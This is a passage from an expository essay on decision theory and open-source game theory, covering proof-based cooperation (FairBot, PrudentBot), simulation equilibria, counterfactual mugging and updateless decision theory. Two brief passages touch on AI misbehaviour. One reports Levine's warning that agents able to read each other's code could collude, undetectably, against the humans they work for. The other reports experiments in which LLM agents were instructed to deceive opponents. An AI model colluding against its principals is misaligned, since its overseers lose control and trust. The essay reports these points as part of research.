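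2. Anyone who has a proof of "*A* and *B*" can extract a proof of each half. PA therefore proves $\square(A \wedge B) \rightarrow (\square A \wedge \square B)$.
3. Together these give $\mathrm{PA} \vdash \square(A \wedge B) \rightarrow (A \wedge B)$.
4. By Löb's theorem, $\mathrm{PA} \vdash A \wedge B$. Both searches succeed and both programs cooperate.

The derivation uses only what each program does when it finds a proof, so the two FairBots can be written in different programming languages. They can also search for proofs in different formal systems if those systems have a suitable common core.

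The same mechanism made the agent in the five-and-ten problem take the five. In both cases, proving a sentence leads the program to act in a way that makes the sentence true. This left the agent worse off, but here it benefits both players. Nothing in the logic favours the better outcome. As Oesterheld points out to Filan, C and D are only labels, and a program that returns a label when it proves that its opponent returns the same one will return that label against its copy. Two copies of a program that defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates, will both defect, so the programmer has to choose the right sentence for the program to try to prove.

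FairBot avoids counterpossibles because it searches for a proof of what its opponent actually does, not of what would happen if FairBot acted otherwise. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) includes a variant that does take its own action into account, by searching for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Against a copy, the two halves of this conditional are equivalent, so the proof is trivial and doesn't need Löb's theorem. The spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem do no harm here. If PA proved that the program defects, the conditional would follow and the program would cooperate, as under the chicken rule. A sound PA therefore can't prove that the program defects.

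### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates unconditionally, although defecting would bring 3 instead of 2 at no risk. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw. They argue that under a broad enough description almost anything counts as an unconditional cooperator. A cold virus could have mutated and made its host much sicker, but nobody repays it for not doing so by going out and infecting friends. Their improved program has a second condition:

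```
def PrudentBot(X):
    if PA proves "X(PrudentBot) = C"
       and PA+1 proves "X(DefectBot) = D": return C
    else: return D
```

DefectBot always defects, and PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. The condition needs this stronger system because FairBot defects against DefectBot only when PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA can't prove that no such proof exists, since that would amount to proving its own consistency. If PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, it would no longer cooperate with itself.

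The outcomes in the table follow from the definitions and from the theorems of Barasz and colleagues. Each cell shows the row program's action, the column program's action and, in brackets, the row program's payoff.

| | FairBot | PrudentBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | C, C (2) | C, C (2) | C, C (2) | D, D (1) |
| **PrudentBot** | C, C (2) | C, C (2) | D, C (3) | D, D (1) |
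| **CooperateBot** | C, C (2) | C, D (0) | C, C (2) | C, D (0) |
| **DefectBot** | D, D (1) | D, D (1) | D, C (3) | D, D (1) |

PrudentBot does at least as well as the other three against every opponent in the table, but it has to refer to a third program to do so. A program that considers only what it can prove about the opponent's behaviour towards itself cannot tell FairBot from CooperateBot, because both provably cooperate with it. Barasz and colleagues prove that any such program that provably cooperates with FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot. PrudentBot can tell them apart because it checks what the opponent does against DefectBot. This check serves the same purpose as asking "what would my opponent do if I defected?", but it doesn't require supposing anything impossible, because the opponent's code really does have an output when its input is DefectBot.

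No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every possible opponent. For example, an opponent might cooperate with everyone except PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues look at programs whose choices depend only on what is provable about their opponents' behaviour. For any two of these that ever act differently, there is a third that cooperates with one and defects against the other.

### Proof searches with a limit

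FairBot as defined above may have to search forever before it can conclude that there is no proof. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, studies a version that could run on a computer. FairBot<sub>*k*</sub> checks every proof of up to about *k* characters, cooperates if one of them shows that the opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects. Two copies defect when *k* is very small, because neither finds a proof, but they cooperate when *k* is enormous. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists about the enormous case, and at first all of them gave a wrong answer or an invalid argument. Most expected both searches to end without a proof.

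The proof requires a version of Löb's theorem for short proofs. Write $\square_n \varphi$ for "φ has a proof of at most *n* characters", and let $p(k)$ be a sentence about the number *k*, such as "two copies of FairBot<sub>*k*</sub> cooperate". Critch proves that for any computable function *f* that grows fast enough,

$$\text{if } \vdash \forall k\,\big(\square_{f(k)}\,p(k) \rightarrow p(k)\big), \text{ then for some } \hat{k},\ \vdash \forall k > \hat{k}\;\, p(k).$$

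How fast *f* must grow depends on how many characters the proof system needs to verify its own proofs. If $\mathcal{E}(n)$ is the number it needs to verify that a given proof of *n* characters exists, then *f* must outgrow $\mathcal{E}(c \log k)$ for every constant *c*. Critch expects $\mathcal{E}$ to be roughly proportional to *n* in a well-designed system, so *f* only needs to outgrow the logarithm of *k*. For FairBot<sub>*k*</sub>, $f(k) = k$, which grows much faster than that.

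The logarithm appears because the proof consists of one argument that covers all large *k* and a last step that fills in the particular value. Writing *k* in binary takes about $\log_2 k$ characters, or 20 for a budget of a million, whereas retracing the two searches would take far more than *k* characters. The proof lengthens very slowly as the budget grows, so it fits inside the budget once *k* is large enough.

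Critch extends this result to pairs of different programs with different budgets. Each must cooperate whenever it finds a proof that its opponent does, and must search further when the opponent's code is longer. If $\mathcal{E}$ is proportional to *n*, a program satisfies his condition when its extra allowance for an opponent's code of length $\ell$ is somewhat above $6\ell^2$ characters. Any two such programs cooperate once both budgets pass some threshold.

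The theorem does not specify this threshold. Levine says that finding an explicit value for a specific proof system is an open problem, and suggests starting with a table of the smallest budgets at which two given programs cooperate. He also refers to a "repaired" version of Critch's cooperation argument, which implies that the original needed a correction. Other researchers have since checked this kind of cooperation by computer, with software that automatically writes the cooperation proofs for pairs of programs. According to Levine, researchers have also conjectured but not proved the outcomes of some specific pairings.

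Critch presents the result as a challenge to causal decision theory. Suppose two FairBots run on separate computers and print their answers at the same moment. What one prints can't affect the other, so on a causal view either would have scored 3 instead of 2 by printing D. Critch replies that no program can score 3 against FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only after it has proved that its opponent does. But a causal decision theorist can still choose to *submit* FairBot, since the opponent's program reads her submission and responds to it. The disagreement concerns only a program that is already running, and it is the same as the disagreement over Newcomb's problem.

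### Running the opponent, with a random stop

Proofs are of little use if the opponent is a large neural network about which nobody can prove anything interesting. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, returns to simulation and ends the regress with a small chance of stopping:

```
def GroundedFairBot(X):
    with probability ε: return C
    otherwise: return X(GroundedFairBot)
```

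When two copies play, each run either stops or starts another. With ε = 0.05, the chance that a player's program leads to exactly *n* runs, counting its own, is $0.05 \times 0.95^{\,n-1}$. The mean is

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon} = \frac{1}{0.05} = 20 \text{ runs},$$

or 19 nested calls below the first run. About one game in twenty takes more than 58 runs. The last run returns C, each earlier run copies it, and so both programs always cooperate. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

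Unlike FairBot, GroundedFairBot is slightly exploitable, because it cooperates with DefectBot 5 per cent of the time. An opponent still does best by always cooperating. If the opponent cooperates with probability *q*, GroundedFairBot cooperates with probability $0.05 + 0.95q$, and the opponent's expected payoff is $1.1 + 0.9q$, which reaches its maximum of 2 at *q* = 1. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, GroundedFairBot also forms a cooperative equilibrium with the proof-based FairBot, so the two players need not agree on a method beforehand.

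*A failed solution to open-source game theory* notes that run time is a drawback, and a smaller ε makes it longer. The method also breaks down with three players. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) show that a program that simulates two opponents starts 2 × (1 − ε) new runs on average. With ε = 0.05 that is 1.9, so the number of runs tends to grow without limit. In their solution, each program first draws its depth from a shared list of random numbers, then passes the simulated programs a shortened list that places them at lower depths. Cooper and colleagues prove a "folk theorem" for these programs. Roughly, any achievable payoffs can arise in equilibrium if every player gets more than the others could limit her to. Without shared random numbers, simulation can't produce all the equilibria that comparing source code can.

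### Watching a simulation together

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) have a single device simulate both agents. Before the agents act, the device simulates their whole situation, including itself, and shows both agents the result. To prevent an infinite chain of simulations, it refuses each request with some probability, for example 1 per cent. The two agents at the bottom of the chain act without having seen a simulation. Each pair above them sees everything that happened below, and only the real pair's actions determine the payoffs.

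The simulated agents need the same device so that an agent who sees a simulation can't tell whether she is real. Otherwise she would know that she was real and would defect. Kovarik and colleagues prove that this recursive set-up is strategically equivalent to an indefinitely repeated game in which the deepest simulation is the first round and reality is the last. An agent who has just watched the simulations below her should give probability 0.01 to being real, just as a player in the repeated game would give probability 0.01 to being in the final round.

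Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection. An agent who defects gets 3 if she is real. If she is simulated, everyone above her sees the defection and defects, so she gets 1. Her expected payoff is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.02, compared with 2 for cooperating. Neal used the same argument to defend one-boxing, but here the design of the device fixes the probability of being simulated. The argument involves only causal effects, because a simulated agent's choice influences what the agents above her see. It depends on Neal's assumption that a simulated agent cares about the real outcome, and on the agents having no way to test whether they are simulated.

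GroundedFairBot responds only to its opponent's last simulated move, whereas the joint device shows each agent the full history of both players' moves. This supports a wider range of equilibria and works for any number of players. Some of these equilibria are still undesirable, including mutual defection and cases where one agent extorts the other, for example by demanding to defect against a cooperating partner whenever the number of simulations below them is divisible by ten.

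Cooperation may also harm outsiders. Levine warns that agents that can read each other's code could collude against the humans they work for, in ways those humans could neither match nor detect. The theorems do not rule this out, since any arrangement that benefits the two players counts as a success.

### When there is no proof yet

FairBot defects if its search budget runs out, whether the opponent is DefectBot or a program that would cooperate but is too complicated to analyse in time. An agent with logical uncertainty could use evidence weaker than a proof. Suppose she treats her own choice as evidence about her opponent's, and thinks the two will match with probability *m*. With the payoffs used here, she expects 2*m* from cooperating and 3 − 2*m* from defecting, so she should cooperate when *m* is above 0.75. FairBot defects without a proof, even when other evidence would justify 99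 per cent confidence that the opponent will cooperate. A logical inductor could in principle supply such probabilities.

But probabilities don't produce cooperation the way Löb's theorem does. Suppose each of two programs cooperates with exactly the probability it assigns to the other's cooperation. Then any shared probability is self-consistent, including 0. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* describes this as a loss from the move to probabilistic agents. It discusses NicerBot, a program that cooperates with a probability slightly higher (by some ε) than the one it expects from its opponent. NicerBot gets this expectation from a reflective oracle, an idealised device that can answer questions about programs that consult it.

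Two NicerBots raise each other's probability of cooperating until both reach 1, but NicerBot is not a best response to itself. An opponent that cooperates with probability 1 − ε still gets full cooperation, so it can occasionally defect without penalty and earn 2 + ε on average. GroundedFairBot doesn't have this weakness, because any drop in its opponent's probability of cooperating lowers its own. It can also query an oracle instead of simulating its opponent. It then cooperates with probability ε, and otherwise with the probability that the oracle gives for its opponent's cooperation. Two copies always cooperate, because their shared probability *p* must satisfy *p* = ε + (1 − ε)*p*, which holds only at *p* = 1. This version is a probabilistic counterpart to FairBot, but it needs an idealised oracle. Filan treats the proof-based results as a model of agents that have good beliefs about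 each other, but not necessarily proofs. He does not know whether anything like Löb's theorem holds for such agents.

### Programs that language models write

Language models can now write such programs. They can also estimate what an opponent's program will do without running it or proving anything about it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses them this way, as approximate interpreters of the opponent's code.

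Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, began by testing how well models read code. They took 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public library. Given a strategy's source code, a model had to predict whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best performer, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6 per cent of the time on the original code and 84.2 per cent after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. Mistral Small, a weaker model, was right 40.2 per cent of the time when it answered directly and 79.7 per cent when it reasoned step by step first. The models made more mistakes on strategies that involve chance.

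In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game against each other. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid and can take coins that belong to the other. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran each pairing ten times, with ten stages per run. At each stage, both agents saw the opponent's program from the previous stage and wrote a new one, which then played ten rounds. The programs could also read each other's code during play. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped.

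The deceptive agents did not substantially outperform their opponents. A language model classed only 9.9 per cent of the later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous program, so the agents were reacting to each other. But the programs themselves read code most often at the first stage and much less often after that, and in the prisoner's dilemma the agents settled on simple variants of tit for tat. The experimenters then used the average payoffs to simulate how a mixed population would evolve. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff-maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive ones were both stable.

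These experiments show that models can predict much of a program's behaviour from its text. They are weak evidence about the one-shot dilemma, because over ten rounds a program can reward or punish its opponent for past moves without predicting anything. None of the programs had to resolve the circularity that FairBot resolves, in which each program's choice depends on a conclusion about the other's.

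## Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi

Agents in the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge do badly because of what they conclude about their own choices, but an agent in counterfactual mugging does badly on average if she acts on something she has correctly learned about the world. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes Omega, an honest predictor that is always right. Omega has tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and now asks the agent for $100. On heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay on tails. She had not heard of the game before the toss, and she will never meet Omega again.

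Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

$$0.5 \times 10{,}000 - 0.5 \times 100 = 4{,}950 \text{ dollars},$$

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once she knows that the coin came up tails, paying costs her $100 and brings her nothing. In the transparent Newcomb problem, an agent who leaves the $1,000 behind still goes home with a million. Here the agent who pays ends up poorer than the one who refuses, and the $10,000 belongs to a case that did not happen.

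CDT and EDT agents both refuse when Omega asks, but LessWrong's *updateless decision theory* points out that both would have agreed to the deal beforehand. With warning, they could have signed a contract that would cost them $1,000 if they refused. In Nesov's problem they get no warning, so they can rely only on their way of making decisions.

Whether paying is better depends on who else the agent might have met. A reader of Nesov's post invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If No-mega turns up with probability *p* and Omega otherwise, paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) on average and refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 0.33. An agent who chooses by her earlier beliefs can't dismiss No-mega just because she met Omega.

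### Updateless decision theory

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai first set out in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), recommends paying. The agent knows its own source code and its present input, which includes its memories. It has a list of programs that the universe might be, with a weight for each. For each possible output, it works out how these programs would run if its code returned that output on that input, and picks the output with the highest expected utility.

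The agent never lowers a program's weight because of what it has seen. If a program never gives the agent its present input and doesn't otherwise depend on the agent's output, it runs the same whatever the agent chooses, so it doesn't affect the comparison between choices. In counterfactual mugging, both cases depend on what the agent does on the input "tails". If the coin lands tails, the universe runs the agent on that input, and if it lands heads, Omega predicts what the agent would do on it. Both cases keep their weight of one half, so the agent pays.

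A UDT agent can still use evidence. In another of Dai's examples, someone draws balls from an urn that starts with five red and five white balls, and the agent must give the probability that the next ball is red. After three reds it should answer 2/7, as an ordinary Bayesian would, because the answer it gives after three reds affects its score only when the first three balls are red.

Demski and colleagues write Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, as

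$$\pi^*(o) = \underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}\left(u \mid \pi^*(o) = a\right),$$

where *o* is the observation, *u* is utility, $\pi^*$ is the agent's policy, and the expectation uses the prior. This version can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice. The experimenter erases its memory in between, but tells it which try it is on. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it gives probability *g* to its other self pressing green, green is worth 10 × *g* and red 5 × (1 − *g*), so it presses red whenever *g* is below a third. Dai's correction, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once:

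$$\pi^* = \underset{\pi}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}\left(u \mid \pi^* = \pi\right).$$

FDT is updateless too, but like UDT 1.0 it chooses one response at a time.

### The high-or-low card game

An agent can have reason to ignore what it has learned even without a perfect predictor. In a game that Demski and Garrabrant describe, Alice receives a High or a Low card at random and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high. Alice loses *p*² dollars, and Bob's own penalties make honesty his best strategy. He can't see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she thinks.

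Suppose Alice's card is low. If she shows it, *p* is 0 and she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will infer that any card she hides is high, and a high card will cost her a dollar, so her expected loss is 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob can only say one half, and she loses 25 cents whichever card she has.

Before the deal, Alice would want to commit to hiding every card. Once she sees a low card, she would rather show it. Like paying Omega, hiding it costs her money now (25 cents) for the sake of the 75 cents she would have saved if she had been dealt a high card. Demski and Garrabrant treat this game and counterfactual mugging as equivalent. An updateless agent hides the low card without having to commit beforehand.

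### A digit in place of the coin

Later in 2009, Nesov replaced the coin with a mathematical fact in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*. Omega calculates the 10,000th decimal digit of π, which is 8, and asks for $100 because the digit is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given $10,000 to an agent that would have paid the $100 for an even digit.

An agent that has not calculated the digit can give each parity a probability of one half, so paying is again worth $4,950. But the case in which the agent is rewarded is now mathematically impossible. A logically omniscient prior gives that case probability 0, so under that prior a policy of paying is worth −$100. UDT therefore recommends paying only if the agent's prior gives weight to the impossible case and the agent keeps that weight after calculating the digit.

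Nesov argues against the intuition that a coin could have landed either way but a digit could not have been different. If the universe is deterministic, the coin could land only one way too. One can also treat the digit's position as random. If Omega had asked about the 10,001st digit instead, the answer would have been 5, which is odd, and nothing impossible would have happened. Still, *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty* (2020) points out that one can describe two consistent worlds that fit everything the agent knows about the coin, but only one that fits the laws of arithmetic.

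### What the predictor computes

The problem also requires Omega to reason about impossible arithmetic. If the digit is odd, Omega has to decide whether to pay based on what the agent would do if the digit were even. Omega can't learn this by running the agent, because an agent that calculates the digit will find that it is odd.

In Nesov's account, Omega finds the part of the agent's code that calculates whether the digit is odd, replaces it with the answer "even", and runs the result. The altered program contains no contradiction, since it is just a different program. An agent that pays only when the digit is odd will fail this test.

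However, the calculation might be scattered through the agent's workings instead of being a separate part of the code. Nesov replies that the meaning of the question determines which part to replace, and that a remote digit of pi is easier to isolate than a fact such as whether 1 is even, which affects almost everything the agent does. One reader concluded that there is no objective answer to what an agent would do if the digit were even, and that Omega's result depends on how Omega was programmed. If so, no decision rule can do well against every version of Omega. A commenter on a later post proposed that Omega should believe whichever conditional about the agent has the shorter proof, but Eisenstat's counterexample in the Troll Bridge section shows that short proofs can give the wrong hypothetical.

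Omega could instead run the agent on an input stating that the digit is even. This is well defined, because a program has an output on false inputs too, and *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty* adopts this reading. It works best if the agent believes the input without checking it. An agent who calculates the digit herself would notice the falsehood, unless Omega also tampers with her calculation. But if Omega might do that, an agent whose calculation returns "even" can't tell whether the digit is even or Omega has altered her code. She then has an ordinary reason to pay, since she may be the simulation, as in Neal's defence of one-boxing.

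In a comment on the 2020 post, Demski suggests avoiding the difficulty by returning to the card game. Alice's card could come from a pseudorandom generator that neither player can predict, so that a mathematical fact determines it. Bob then only has to know Alice's strategy, and doesn't need to imagine arithmetic being different.​​

This version answers the objection that the predictor's task is undefined, but it doesn't settle whether Alice should still hide a low card once she can compute how the generator works.

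### A weak builder and a strong successor

The conflict is sharpest when one agent designs another. In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), an AI has to write a program that will face the mugging with a digit of π. The AI can't calculate the digit, but its program will be able to, and the AI keeps the program's winnings and bears its losses. The AI only has to decide whether the program pays when Omega asks. Writing a program that pays amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that gives both parities a reasonable probability will therefore write a program that pays.

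The successor, however, can prove that the digit is even, so Omega's request looks to it like a request to pay because 2 + 2 = 4. If it decides afresh from what it knows, it refuses. If a decision theory recommends that the builder write a program that pays, but recommends that the program refuse, its recommendations conflict, and the builder has a reason to give its successor a different theory.

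Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi is the main argument for a fixed logical prior, a set of probabilities for mathematical statements that the agent keeps using to make choices even after it learns which statements are true. UDT was supposed to make precommitment unnecessary, but without such a prior, agents would still need to precommit whenever a bet depended on a calculation. One commenter thought that an AI should probably be written to use this prior, but that Dai was asking the harder question of which theory to follow oneself.

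Another commenter saw a reason to refuse in how UDT treats observations. A UDT agent that sees tails learns where it is within a fixed collection of possible worlds, whereas one that calculates a digit learns what the collection contains. That changes the value of its whole policy, and by the new valuation paying is a mistake. So someone could consistently pay in the coin version and refuse in the digit version. But a builder who writes a program that reasons this way still loses $4,950 in expectation.

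### Constructing a logical prior

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes three attempts, mostly by its author and Paul Christiano, to construct a logical prior. The first adds axioms to a theory at random and checks only that the result has no *short* proof of a contradiction. This process can get stuck when adding either an axiom or its negation would create such a proof.

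The second approach scores each complete theory by the share of consistency requirements it meets. It counts "if A, then B" as true if the best-scoring theory with both A and B scores as well as the best one with A. Under this test, the axioms of PA imply both that PA is consistent and that it is inconsistent, because adding either claim to PA gives a consistent theory.

The third attempt draws valid proofs at random, with probabilities that depend on their length, from several theories. Some of these theories may be inconsistent, such as PA plus "the billionth digit of π is even". The method keeps only the proofs that show what the universe returns if the agent does *a*, and defines the probability of a payoff *u* given *a* as the share of those proofs that end in *u*. Finitely many samples are enough to estimate this probability.

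An agent with this prior might pay Omega but also bet blindly when it would do better to calculate. Suppose a bet wins $10 if the digit is odd and loses $5 if it is even. If the agent gives each outcome probability 1/2, accepting blindly is worth $2.50, whereas calculating the digit and accepting only if it is odd is worth $5. In the mugging, an agent that calculates first and pays only if that helps gets nothing whether the digit is odd or even. The 2013 post handles both cases by having the agent choose a program to run instead of an action. The best program for the straight bet calculates the digit, and the best one for the mugging pays Omega. This method still needs a suitable prior, and the post gives no rule for choosing the weights of the inconsistent theories. The next section examines policy selection, a related method in which the agent thinks briefly before it chooses.

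### Objections to a fixed logical prior

A physical coin has an obvious probability, but a logical inductor's early beliefs have no guarantees, so Demski and colleagues call them a "terrible" prior. If the agent thinks for longer before fixing its prior, it may learn the digit and refuse to pay. *two types of updatelessness* doubts that there is a good place to stop thinking. The agent should know little enough to pay Omega, but enough to understand the game. If the mugging depends on whether a large number is prime, for example, checking for small factors changes the odds a little, and each further test changes them again, until the agent knows the answer.

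The agent may also lose a lot of money by never using what it knows. In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Omega returns a week after the first mugging and asks for money again, based on the same coin toss. The agent's prior still gives heads and tails equal weight, so it pays again. If Omega came every week, the agent would lose $5,200 in a year over a single toss whose result it already knew. By its prior this is still a good policy, because it would have collected $10,000 each time if the coin had landed heads. The arithmetic seems sound, but the example shows how heavily the theory relies on beliefs the agent held before it knew anything.

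Demski and Garrabrant note that UDT only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee all the possibilities, whereas an embedded agent has to be able to think of new ones. If the earlier self never conceived of a situation, it has no view about what to do in it.

A further objection involves more than one agent. The 2013 post traces its puzzle to a bargaining problem of Dai's, in which one agent values only paperclips and another values only staples. The paperclip agent is in charge because of a digit of π, and it can either have 10<sup>10</sup> paperclips or let the other have 10<sup>20</sup> staples. The staple agent asks it to keep to the deal that both would have wanted before they knew the digit. According to the beliefs they held then, both do better if each keeps to that deal.

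But early beliefs can also lead agents into conflict. Suppose two agents must divide a sum and get nothing if their demands add up to more than the whole. If one agent commits to demanding most of it before working out what the other will do, the other may have no better option than to take the rest. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit first, and to avoid thinking that might make it back down. This is called a commitment race, and if both agents commit to demanding most of the sum, both get nothing. A fixed logical prior has much the same effect as an early commitment, because the agent keeps acting on what looked best before it had done much thinking.

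One compromise is to update on calculations but not on observations. Such an agent pays when the mugging uses a coin and refuses when it uses a digit of pi, though it can commit in advance to paying if it foresees a logical mugging. If it doesn't foresee one, it gives up some expected money. The agent also has to distinguish calculations from observations, and reading a digit off a calculator's display seems to be both.

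### A version in which paying always wins

The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma is a symmetric variant that avoids the usual objection to paying, which is that the agent who pays never receives the benefit. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin falls, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin fallen the other way. *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* says that its author and the LessWrong user Cousin_It discovered the variant independently.

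| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always pay** | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| **Pay on heads only** | −100 | 10,000 | 4,950 |
| **Pay on tails only** | 10,000 | −100 | 4,950 |
| **Never pay** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent who always pays gets $9,900 for certain, and one who never pays gets nothing. The two middle rows are the original mugging, which averages $4,950. If the agent's choice on one side of the coin is held fixed, refusing on the other side saves $100, just as defecting in a prisoner's dilemma benefits a player when the other player's choice is held fixed.

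*Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty* applies the game to a digit of π. Omega runs the agent on an input that may describe an impossible case. As before, an agent that pays gets $9,900 whatever the digit is. The post takes this as evidence that agents shouldn't consider only the branch they are in, and therefore as a reason to pay in the original mugging.

Demski replies in the comments that someone can pay in this variant and still refuse in the original, because paying here is better even in the branch that happened. An EDT agent can also earn the $9,900 if it believes that its responses to heads and tails are closely correlated. Both replies succeed. The variant shows that an agent can lose money in the actual world by treating its responses to the two outcomes as independent, but not that it should give up $100 for the sake of an outcome it knows did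 not occur.

In Demski's terms, the variant requires only "all-upside" updatelessness, whereas the original mugging has a mixed upside. *Two types of updatelessness* suggests that people may really want the all-upside kind, and that the mixed kind fails when the uncertainty is logical.

### When an updateless agent keeps its own rule

The successor argument assumes that a good decision theory should not recommend replacing itself. CDT fails this test in Newcomb's problem. Demski and colleagues prove three results about when UDT passes it, all for agents with ordinary probabilities. Each result shows the agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself, so it might still be indifferent.

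UDT 1.1 gains nothing by rewriting its own code if a policy's expected utility depends only on its outward behaviour. Under that assumption, any policy that includes rewriting has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without it. The assumption fails in Troll Bridge, where the troll's response depends on why the agent crosses. The proof is short but doesn't help much in understanding trust, because UDT 1.1 chooses every response in one calculation and never has to rely on a later self whose choices it can't foresee. The builder in the π problem does have to rely on such a later self.

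UDT 1.0 considers one response at a time, so it needs protection against failures like the one with the two buttons. The second theorem simply adds the assumption that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, then each of its actions looks at least as good too. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because it comes close to assuming that the agent trusts itself. Their third theorem has the agent reason about its own decision procedure instead, and makes five assumptions:

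- a self-modification changes only one response, which belongs to a different observation and is not itself a self-modification;
- rewriting a response is worth the same as pretending to rewrite it when the agent would give the new response anyway;
- the agent expects at least as much from "whatever action turns out best" in the other situation as from the best specific action it could name;
- its best response there stays the best when it takes into account its best response here;
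- it is certain that it follows UDT 1.0.

Here the agent doesn't need to know what its later self will do, but the third assumption is still very strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing which move it is. The builder in the π problem can't satisfy this assumption, because its estimates of what its successor will achieve depend on calculations it hasn't done.

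They use another variant of the mugging to describe what they want from a theory of logical uncertainty. Omega's coin has an unknown bias, and the agent watches some practice tosses first. Omega asks for $10 on heads, and on tails gives $100 to agents who would have paid. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after the practice tosses she actually saw, UDT 1.1 recommends using those tosses to estimate the bias and paying if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses she might have seen, UDT 1.1 recommends ignoring them and paying regardless. The agent therefore learns from the evidence exactly when Omega's reasoning takes it into account.

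Demski and colleagues would like an agent to treat its calculations the same way, which would limit the damage from a terrible prior. Because calculations are not observations from a fixed list, they propose treating the agent's entire belief state as the observation, so that a policy maps belief states to actions. However, a logical inductor assigns probabilities to only finitely many sentences at any time, and a sentence describing its whole future belief state is far too long to be among them. Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that extends its probabilities to such sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this modification, with some further conditions, would allow a theorem like their third for agents with logical uncertainty. Earlier work by Martín Soto and Demski had produced a version of UDT for such agents, but no theorem showing that the agents would keep it.

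## An agent that can simulate its predictor

In counterfactual mugging with a digit of π, an agent loses money on average by acting on a digit it has calculated. An agent can also do worse by calculating a prediction about itself. In the version of Newcomb's problem called "agent simulates predictor", the predictor has too little computing power to run the agent's program, so it relies on a general understanding of how the agent decides and how much the agent can compute. The agent can run the predictor in full and learn what is in box B before choosing. Gary Drescher, who also devised the transparent Newcomb problem, posed this as a difficulty for updateless decision theory (UDT). Vladimir Slepnev, whose *What a reduction of “could” could look like* had introduced agents that search for proofs, published a formal version in May 2011.

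### Why the stronger agent gets less

Suppose the agent takes whichever option pays more given everything it has worked out. The predictor can then reason as follows:

1. The agent will run the predictor before it chooses, so it will know whether box B is full.
2. If the agent finds that box B is full, it will compare $1,001,000 for both boxes with $1,000,000 for one, and take both.
3. If it finds that box B is empty, it will compare $1,000 with nothing, and again take both.
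4. The agent therefore takes both boxes in either case, so box B should stay empty.

This argument takes a few lines and doesn't require running the agent. The agent then simulates the predictor, finds that box B is empty, takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

A weaker agent that can't simulate the predictor has to reason in general terms. It knows that the predictor is good at working out what agents like it will do. It therefore expects $1,000,000 from taking one box and $1,000 from taking both, so it takes one. The predictor can follow this reasoning as easily as the agent can, so it fills the box.

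UDT ignores an agent's *observations* when comparing policies, but this agent learns the prediction by calculating it. The agent then assigns the prediction probability 1, whichever action it imagines taking.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* constructs one case of each kind with agents that search for proofs. It uses Peano arithmetic (PA) and the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC). ZFC is stronger and proves that PA is sound. In both cases the agent looks for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then nothing, and takes the first action for which it finds one.

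In the successful case, the predictor searches all PA proofs, while the agent searches only ZFC proofs up to a certain length. Because the agent's search is finite, PA can prove what the agent does, so the predictor is always right. ZFC has a short proof that the predictor is always right, because ZFC proves that PA is sound. The agent therefore finds a proof that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and no proof of anything better, so it takes one box and gets the $1,000,000.

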